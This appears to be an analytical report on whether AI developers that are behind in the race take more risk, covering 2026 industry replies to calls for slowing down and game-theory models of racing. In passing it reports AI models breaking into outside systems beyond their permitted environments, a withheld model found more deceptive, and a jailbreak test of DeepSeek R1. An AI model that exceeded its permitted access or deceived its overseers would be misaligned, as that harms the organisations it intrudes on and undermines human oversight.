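It is much harder to show that being behind Airbus caused the crashes. Cheap training appeals to airlines whoever is ahead, so Boeing might have made the same promises even if it had been the market leader. Nobody can know how it would have designed MCAS with two more years. Indonesia's investigation of the first crash listed nine contributing factors, including wrong assumptions about pilots' reactions, reliance on one sensor, and a badly calibrated replacement part. Rivalry with Airbus was not on the list, but accident investigators don't usually trace causes back that far.

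The case also differs from the models in that the disaster did not harm both competitors. US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, while Airbus could keep selling the A320neo.

Boeing also doesn't look much like the trailing developer in the theory, which knows the odds and decides that a dangerous attempt is better than defeat. A company in Boeing's position can take a very large risk without deciding to. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. On the committee's evidence, commercial pressure gave Boeing reasons not to examine that assumption more closely and not to draw regulators' attention to MCAS.

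## What have AI developers that are behind said and done about slowing down?

AI developers have no agreed measure of how far behind they are, whereas Boeing could count Airbus's orders. The developers' ranking in late 2026 depends on whether one compares released models, unreleased models or computing power.

The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. That score doesn't cover Meta's more capable version, Muse Wonder Full. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones.

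The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so a rival that looks only at their products will underestimate how far behind it is. Anthropic and OpenAI are probably close to each other in capability. In October 2026, both announced that their AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic credits the core algorithm to an internal version of its Claude model.

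Developers rank differently by computing power than by their models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, so Musk's AI company, xAI, has a hardware advantage that its released models don't reflect. By contrast, Chinese developers' models are much closer to the frontier than their hardware would suggest. By the logic of Gan's simulation, a pause with Chinese developers should be easier to enforce than one with a rival that has equal computing power.

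### Calls for a slower race

Hassabis and Amodei spoke in favour of a pause at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, but both made it depend on what their competitors did. On 28 July, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them signed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it ever became necessary, though they did not call for a slowdown yet.

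Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists employees of Meta, xAI, Mistral and Hugging Face, which are not among the leaders, as signatories. In a copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous. The two companies that endorsed the statement were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

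Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among American developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no laboratory was in a position to slow down alone. Anthropic had argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting a wider public discussion. Stephen Downes quotes these words in a commentary on Amodei's essay.

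That essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. He did not propose halting the training of new models. He also promised that under a coordinated slowdown the companies would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead.

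The other leading companies agreed quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected the replies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that progress would still be rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI also promised to accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis thought the direction was right, though the details needed work.

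### What the trailing companies answered

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, did not want to join a coordinated slowdown. Huamani reports that Zuckerberg argued each company should move at whatever pace it needs to train its models safely, and that significant liability for any harm gives it good reason to do so.

This argument is reasonable for a faulty product whose victims can sue, but much weaker for a shared disaster. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to order the payment. A company in Zuckerberg's position would try to avoid smaller accidents but could still accept too much risk of the largest ones.

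Mistral, a three-year-old French company and Europe's main hope for a frontier developer, said that some established companies were using the moment to push for regulation that would favour them (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, described the plan as "Making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, said the debate was irrelevant to European firms because they first had to catch up.

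Abbou's answer is almost exactly the strategy of the trailing firm in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, which races until it catches up. But the firm in the model then slows down, and European companies have not promised to do so. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in late September that his company would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). A month later he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

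Mensch also called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence". He had some grounds for this, since the best-known accidents of 2026 happened at the companies asking for a slowdown. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. A company with no such accident might well ask why it should slow down too. But Mistral's clean record could also mean that its systems are less capable or that it monitors them less closely.

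Meta also had an accident. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Meta and OpenAI among the companies whose models reached beyond their test environments. Meta's released models are well behind the leaders', so its accident is better evidence than OpenAI's or Anthropic's that a trailing developer can itself cause harm, at least on this scale.

Some trailing companies accepted part of Amodei's plan. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts and shares AI models, thought it was time to accelerate but endorsed independent evaluators. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of evaluators, but objected to a handful of companies controlling the process. Inspection sets a trailing company back less than a slowdown does, because the company can still catch up while being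 inspected.

People who don't run AI companies also criticized the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic, which made the proposal, was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, objected that a few large companies would decide what counts as dangerous, choose their own inspectors and be exempt from competition law.

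A leader's proposal can be right even if it is self-interested, since in Fudenberg and Koh's example both firms do better when they pace themselves than when they race. But the leader's self-interest does make the details important. A limit on only the most advanced models would let Mistral catch up, whereas a limit on every company's rate of progress would keep the companies in their present order.

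### The reply from China

China had more reason than Europe to read Amodei's essay as a plan to keep it behind. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. Beijing called his plan a Cold War script, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

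*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, argued that the real aim of the companies calling for a slowdown was to maintain market dominance. Global Times is not a neutral observer, but it correctly noted that these companies were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to go public.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the trailing firm welcomes the leader's slowdown because it can catch up. Amodei's plan would slow frontier AI development while holding China back. He believes a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself, so unlike the profit-seeking firms in the model, he has a reason to prefer a lasting gap. Chinese officials have no reason to share that preference.

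American officials were no more willing to stop. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the importance of staying ahead.

The Chinese government's answer is a poor guide to what DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of the country's leading developers, would choose for themselves. They may have to slow down anyway. In November 2026 *The Business Times* cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Because a lack of hardware would cause that slowdown, it would not be evidence of how Moonshot weighs the risk of disaster.

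### Does position predict the answer?

Position in the race predicts the September replies fairly well.

| Developer | Position in late 2026 | Reply to the call for pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At or near the front | Made the proposal |
| OpenAI | At or near the front | Supported it |
| Google DeepMind | At or near the front | Supported its direction |
| xAI | Behind in released models, ahead in the size of its largest data centre | Supported it |
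| Microsoft | Behind with its own models | Welcomed pacing, but not under the control of a few companies |
| Meta | Behind | Rejected a coordinated slowdown |
| Mistral | Further behind | Refused to slow down |

xAI is the clearest exception. Musk may expect his data centres to put him in front, or he may simply believe what he says, since he has warned about AI for years. His support has not always been a guide to his actions. He signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he launched xAI the same year.

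Seven companies are too few to separate the effect of being ahead or behind from the effects of other differences between them. Mistral and Hugging Face depend on openly shared models, which many safety rules would restrict. European governments want to rely less on American technology regardless of how dangerous AI is. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also opposed the slowdown, although Nvidia is not behind in the race and sells chips to most of the competitors.

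The replies also didn't require any company to change what it was doing. A leader could praise pacing without slowing down, and a trailing company could refuse a request that nobody could enforce.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies give up more when they commit to restraint in their safety frameworks, where they publish the precautions that a dangerous capability requires. Several of these frameworks have let a company do less if its rivals do less. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the date of each version matters.

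OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

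Meta's framework of the same month had a less obvious version. Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list. The word "uniquely" makes this rule less likely to stop a trailing developer, because a rival's model may already make the same attack possible. Meta's model would then not uniquely enable the attack, however dangerous the model is.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that it had dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures in place. He reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders both considered the company to be ahead in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic could therefore continue while behind at a level of risk that would make it delay if it were ahead.

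A clause that compares a company only with its worst rival is the right rule if only the most advanced system is dangerous, and it is defensible if a second reckless developer adds almost nothing to the danger from the first. It fails if the systems can go wrong independently, because it leaves out the danger that a second release adds.

By September 2026 Anthropic arguably met both of its conditions, because Karpf was describing it as the winner and Amodei was warning of catastrophic damage within a year. Anthropic still did not promise to slow down alone.

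### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI is the best-documented case of restraint in 2026. It paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

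On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

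OpenAI was not far behind anyone at the time. Karpf thought that Anthropic was beating it commercially, but OpenAI had released a new model less than a month earlier, so it lost relatively little by holding back the next one. The same decision would have been harder for a developer with nothing competitive to sell. After a summer of embarrassing accidents, OpenAI would also have borne much of the harm itself if GPT-6.1 Astra had misbehaved. Either ordinary commercial caution or concern about a disaster for everyone could therefore explain its decision.

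The delay was also short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI had declined to use a system it didn't trust, which is different from developing more slowly, although it says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the story appeared during an event where OpenAI was presenting more independent AI products. On the same day, Altman said the company would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Waiting might relieve some of the pressure from investors, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

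### A trailing developer's release

DeepSeek was behind when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had shown the first model of that kind. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, so it could not take the model back. The accompanying paper explained the training methods in detail but contained very little about safety. A revised version, published in the journal *Nature* that September, included a fuller account of safety tests.

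By then, researchers at Cisco had tested R1 with 50 harmful requests, disguised to get past a model's safeguards. *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that R1 complied with all of them, while OpenAI's comparable model, o1-preview, complied with 26 percent.

DeepSeek may have skipped safety work because it was in a hurry, had a small team, or didn't think R1 was dangerous. The last view had some basis, since R1 did not advance the frontier. OpenAI, a leading developer, did almost as badly in the same test, where its older GPT-4o model complied with 86 percent of the requests.

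The three developers with the strongest models got the three best grades in the December 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*. The index is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and this edition covered eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Z.ai each got a D, and Alibaba a D−.

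The index is weak evidence that being behind made the others careless. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead of it, so it was cautious before it took the lead. Its founders had left OpenAI and wanted to build a company known for safety. The index gives a lot of weight to what companies publish, and a rich company can afford more staff to write reports. Chinese developers work under different laws and have less reason to satisfy an American non-profit.

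A fairer test would track how each company's precautions changed as it moved up and down the ranking, as Genakos and Pagliero did with weightlifters. The answer would still be rough, because there are only eight companies and a few years of grades.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that frontier developers should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed that an outside auditor should then assess the controls and that an independent board committee should oversee the whole arrangement. The companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

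The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. None of its reported terms limits how fast a company may develop AI, which helps explain how Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it two weeks after rejecting a slowdown. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the matter as largely settled, as Basu reports.

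Signing the accord therefore left a trailing company like Meta free to catch up as fast as possible. If Meta also honours the terms, its systems should be less dangerous while it catches up. But the accord has no European or Chinese signatories, so Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot have promised nothing under it.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about the same dangers. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to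 keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

None of the announced terms would slow either country's AI development. The incident channel may be the most useful term for China, because a trailing state can avoid the leader's mistakes only if it hears about them in time.

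## Which policies would make restraint worthwhile for a trailing developer?

The White House accord leaves a trailing developer free to hurry, and in most of the models it has good reason to. A policy could weaken that reason by making the developer's technology safer, making losing the race less bad for it, changing its distance from the leader, or holding its rivals to the same rule. Most of these policies can backfire, often because the leader also reacts to them.

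### Safer technology

In Stafford and colleagues' game, a trailing developer gambles when its expected loss from waiting exceeds δ0/(1 − σ1), where δ0 is the chance that its most capable version causes a disaster. Safety research that lowers δ0 makes each attempt less dangerous but also more attractive. The second effect is called risk compensation.

Suppose a developer with an e of 0.5 faces a leader that uses only the weaker version, with δ0 at 0.11 and σ1 at 0.86. The developer's expected loss from waiting is 0.52, well below the cut-off of 0.786, so it waits, and the race ends in disaster about 7 percent of the time. If researchers cut δ0 to 0.07, each of the developer's attempts has a 7 percent chance of disaster and a 7 percent chance of victory. The cut-off drops to 0.5, so the developer starts to gamble, and the total risk of disaster rises to 27 percent.

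Stafford and colleagues chart the effect using their other settings, in which the most capable version almost always produces a result. They fix e at 0.3 and the risk of the weaker version at 5 percent, and vary the risk of the most capable version. Below about 17 percent, the only equilibrium is for every developer to use the most capable version it has. Above that, there is also an equilibrium in which the trailing developer waits, and above about 20 percent there is one in which the leader waits too. The table shows the safest equilibrium at several levels of risk, with totals calculated from the rules of the game for a race that starts with a gap.

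| Risk of each full-capability attempt | What developers do below level 3 | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they become tied | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the trailing developer waits, but both use full capability if tied | 9% |
| 15% | Both always use full capability | 16% |
| 10% | Both always use full capability | 11% |
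| 6% | Both always use full capability | 6% |

A small safety advance that cuts the most capable version's risk from 18 to 15 percent raises the total risk of catastrophe from 9 to 16 percent, because the trailing developer joins the race and the leader responds by using its own most capable version. A large advance, from 18 to 6 percent, lowers the total. Once everyone is using full capability, developers can't become any less cautious, so any further improvement reduces the total risk. But if the risk starts at 25 percent, even a large advance leaves the race more dangerous than before, because the most capable version can't become safer than the weaker one, and at 5 percent per attempt the total would still be about 5 percent.

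Proposition 1 in the same paper establishes the pattern for developers that are tied at level 2. If capability 1 performs moderately well and the weaker version is safe enough, the lowest achievable total risk rises with δ0 until δ0 reaches a threshold, where the risk drops to a lower level and stays there. With the table's settings, tied developers face a total risk of about 21 percent just below the threshold and 9 percent above it. Numerical calculations suggest that the result also holds when one developer is behind.

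Safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter rivals, because they are already using everything they have. With an e of 0.6, the first step in the same calculation is about 31 percent instead of 17. Cutting the risk of an attempt from 25 to 15 percent would then lower the total risk from 27 to 16 percent, whereas the same advance quadruples the total risk between the milder rivals in the table.

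Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back safety results until they would reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could instead work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states use it rather than the dangerous one. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers were still declining to field in 2022 for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to field even though large risks remained.

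This advice is risky to follow. Nobody knows δ0 or e for a real AI system, so a researcher who withholds a partial advance can't tell whether sharing it would tempt a cautious rival or protect the world from a reckless one. The case for withholding is also weak if the trailing developer is already releasing its best systems, as most AI companies are.

### Making defeat easier to bear

Reducing hostility doesn't have this drawback. In Stafford and colleagues' game, a lower e never raises the lowest achievable total risk, whatever the other settings. With a 25 percent risk per full-capability attempt, for example, lowering e from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts that total from 27 percent to 4 percent. Stafford and colleagues suggest building institutions that help rivals trust each other. But it is hard to make a government less afraid of defeat, particularly if its fear is well founded.

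Companies might be able to make restraint worthwhile with a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance that whoever wins will give away a large share of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The clause multiplies e, which measures how bad developers think losing is, by (1 − t)/(1 − t × d), so they behave as if losing were less bad. Here t is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and d measures how developers feel about the causes that receive it, from 0 (as good as winning the money themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

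Take the earlier example, in which e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If d is 0.2, the formulas give the following results:

| Share of the prize given away | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Trailing developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

At 65 percent, the risk of disaster disappears and both developers are better off. The trailing developer gains proportionally more, because it gets a safer race and some benefit from the donations without giving anything up. The leader pays for the clause, but it is much more likely to survive and benefit from what it keeps.

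Developers may want to join before they know who is ahead. With two firms, an e of 0.5 and a μ of 2, both do better by pledging the whole prize if d is at most about 0.4, and they gain more when the race is more dangerous. Once positions are known, a trailing firm wants to join whenever the leader does. But a leader far enough ahead to be fully careful anyway gains nothing by joining, so a trailing firm can't expect a share just because it is far behind.

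The windfall clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This stops a firm from benefiting from a safer race without agreeing to share its own winnings, but it also means that a single refusal blocks the whole agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* also acknowledges that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings to make it pay. The prize must also be something the winner can divide, since donations to medical research, for example, would do little to reassure a government that expects to be dominated militarily.

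### Changing the gap

A race can be more dangerous when the trailing developer is capable but frustrated than when the two sides are tied or the gap is hopeless. Stafford and colleagues therefore consider whether other countries should help one side. If the United States and China were competing over an autonomous weapon, for instance, other countries might help the one behind catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless. Or they might help the leader get so far ahead that the other side would give up.

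They warn against making this a general rule and would rather use the model to recognise dangerous moments than to choose a side. Reducing hostility or persuading both sides not to use the technology may work better. Help for a trailing developer can also stop too soon, leaving it just capable enough to gamble on catching up.

In this game, pushing the leader ahead gives a trailing developer more reason to gamble, mainly because it shortens the time that developer has left. The leader's knowledge has almost no effect on whether the trailing developer's attempt succeeds.

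Export controls on chips could make a trailing developer either less or more likely to gamble. If they make its current systems less effective, so that an attempt ends the race 12 percent of the time instead of 14, a developer with an e of 0.9 stops gambling. But if they don't affect its current systems and cut its rate of learning to a quarter, a developer's expected loss from waiting for a patient leader rises from 0.69 to about 0.82, which is above the cut-off, so it starts gambling. When a developer already has a usable system, controls on the chips needed to train the next one look more like the second case.

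Espionage can close the gap between developers even if no policymaker chooses to close it. Closing the gap may make hostile rivals more careful, but Stafford and colleagues point out that espionage also makes incapable developers capable, and that a leader with a temporary advantage has a reason to use it while it lasts.

### One speed limit for everyone

A trailing developer has more reason to slow down if its rivals must do so too. Gan measures the difference in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using three identical laboratories instead of the two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The dangerous period covers the same stages of AI development as before. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Five percent goes to safety and the rest to customers.

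If there is no catastrophe, all three laboratories keep their businesses, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as its business. A laboratory that arrives a year before its rivals is 2.5 times as likely to win the prize as any one of them. A catastrophe at any laboratory leaves all three with nothing.

Suppose one of three laboratories considers arriving a month later. The delay lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because it discounts the future, and by another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning get worse. The delay also makes its AI less dangerous, but that AI accounts for only a third of the accumulated hazard. Delaying is therefore worthwhile only if a month's delay by all three would lower that hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule delays all three by a month, their odds don't change, and a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

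| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research, but the laboratories still finish because computing power keeps growing. Despite the long delay, each laboratory's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high as in the race.

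Gan then has one laboratory slow down while the other two respond as they like:

| Share the restrained laboratory spends on capability | Share its rivals choose | Catastrophe if it slows alone | Catastrophe if all three follow the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One laboratory's restraint reduces the risk by only 27 to 30 percent as much as the same rule would if it bound everyone. Cutting the risk from 75 to 57 percent is still worthwhile, but it leaves the restrained laboratory worse off. By the model's formulas, that laboratory's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while its rivals' payoffs roughly double. A voluntary promise by all three laboratories would not last either, since each could gain by speeding up again.

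Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the laboratories' total value and that computing power doubles every six months. He also sets the racing laboratories' research share at 50 percent, then adjusts how much a head start matters until the laboratories would choose that share. The speed of the race is therefore an input, while the 69 months is a result. If a head start mattered half as much, the laboratories would spend only 8 percent on capability and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If the race carried a 25 percent risk, the common rule would lower it to about 4 percent. If safety research taught the laboratories nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

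None of the laboratories starts behind, unlike Mistral and Meta. If every company had to devote the same share of its computing power to research, the ones behind would stay behind. They might accept this if they thought the alternative was a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but European companies have shown no sign of believing that.

### Sharing discoveries, and auditing safety

Openness could have the same effect as a speed limit. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so all work from the same frontier. No laboratory can lead or trail, so speed no longer improves anyone's odds. Each laboratory's research also makes the shared frontier more dangerous, so each takes all of that danger into account. The laboratories therefore choose the same slow pace as they would under a speed limit, without being forced to.

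Real releases are very different from those in Gan's model. A laboratory that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. If only the trailing companies publish, as Mistral and DeepSeek do with many of their models, the leaders can use those companies' discoveries while keeping their own private. Gan's result therefore gives little support to open source as companies now practise it.

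In this model, the White House accord does not slow the race, because it does not change the laboratories' reasons for speed. Its audits might lead them to do more safety work, but they would use some of the added safety to go faster. If each laboratory used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the share for capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common speed rule, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

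Better safety methods have a similar effect. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements that Gan tries, speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. This is milder than the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe, because the laboratories adjust their speed incrementally instead of switching from waiting to gambling. These results suggest that audits are worthwhile even if they don't slow any laboratory down.

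### Fewer competitors

A company may race even when it expects the outcome to be bad for everyone, including the winner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens once the number of firms passes a critical level. In a hypothetical race among five firms, a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and there is a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −4 to every firm. The expected value of winning is then 0.7 − 1.2, or −0.5. But a firm that drops out still faces the same risk from the others' race, so it expects to lose 1.2. If it stays in, its one-in-five chance of winning reduces that expected loss to 1.06.

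This reasoning holds only if the firm's own participation adds little danger. If staying in raised the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to more than about 33 percent, the firm would do better to leave. If its managers care at all about the harm it would suffer, a trailing developer with a small chance of winning and a dangerous system should therefore be among the first to drop out.

Consolidation into fewer, larger firms reduces the pressure in this model, so each firm devotes more of its resources to safety. The three economists favour combining a limit on the number of competitors with support that gives the remaining firms "room to pursue both safety and new capability", according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of them work. They also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, which could lead private companies to be more cautious. In Gan's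 figures, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing laboratories, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the economists, reached a different result. In its model, each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more competitive, but the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted technology. The risk is lowest with one developer and highest with two, provided in the latter case that each would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning. With more players, a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to decide who wins, so each has less reason to try it. Merging a trailing developer into the leader could therefore make the race more dangerous if it left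 exactly two competitors.

Polborn's model also implies that a trailing developer can't make the world safer by setting an example. If it is more careful than its most reckless rival, it only lowers its own chance of winning. In equilibrium, all players are equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player that most wants to win, so a policy that changed the minds of all the other players would not reduce the risk.

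These models' conclusions differ partly because their assumptions about danger differ. In Polborn's model, a second reckless system adds no danger beyond the first, while in Gan's, each laboratory's system adds more. The case for consolidation is stronger if systems can fail independently. Either way, consolidation is a policy for companies. A government willing to accept the concentration of power could let Meta sell its AI business to Google, but nobody can merge the American and Chinese programmes.

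### A promise that rivals believe

UChicago Harris describes another way out of the race. If one company can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can benefit. The promise has to be credible because a company that could quietly speed up again would be tempted to do so once its rivals had slowed down. The economists also use this reasoning to explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development, since a rule that binds every company relieves each of the pressure to cut corners on safety.

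Rivals don't always respond this way. In Gan's model, a slower laboratory leaves more of the prize for its rivals to compete for, but it also makes each of them more likely to win without hurrying. When one laboratory slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is large enough compared with the business that each keeps anyway, and otherwise they speed up. With two laboratories, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be more than three times as large as that business, and with four, more than eight times. A promise is therefore more likely to work between two close rivals than among many.

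It also matters who makes the promise. A leader in Gan's model would give up a good chance of the prize, while a developer far behind has little to give up but also little influence on anyone else's odds. The best candidate is probably a trailing developer close enough to worry the leader, although the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh differ on whether the leader would respond by taking more care.

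### Making the developer pay

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes imposing a loss on only the developer that deploys because, in its analysis, a shared loss cancels out of the decision to deploy.

Suppose deployment costs 1, the system is safe with a probability of 90 percent, the winner takes the whole prize, and each of two developers would lose 10 in a catastrophe. Each developer deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than 1/0.9, or 1.11, because it expects the other to deploy if it doesn't. Without a rival, it would wait until the prize was worth 2.22, the point at which it expects to gain. The paper calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where developers deploy even though they expect to lose. Someone who counted both developers' losses would wait until the prize was worth 3.33.

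A liability of 5 for causing a catastrophe raises the first figure from 1.11 to 1.67, and a liability of 20 raises it to 3.33. In general, the liability must be twice a single developer's loss. This is a minimum, since it leaves out everyone except the two developers.

No developer could pay such a sum after a global catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes a partial solution, which is to require the money in advance. A developer would put it in escrow or a catastrophe bond and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Developers still couldn't afford the full amount if the danger were extinction, but they might be able to for smaller disasters, and even a partial deposit would deter them somewhat.

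Sharing the prize would influence the same decision by making losing less bad. In the example, guaranteeing the loser a third of the prize raises the deployment point to 3.33, as a liability of 20 does. A trailing developer should find this much more attractive than liability. It may be unable to raise a large deposit, and a rule requiring one could force it out of the race, leaving only richer companies.

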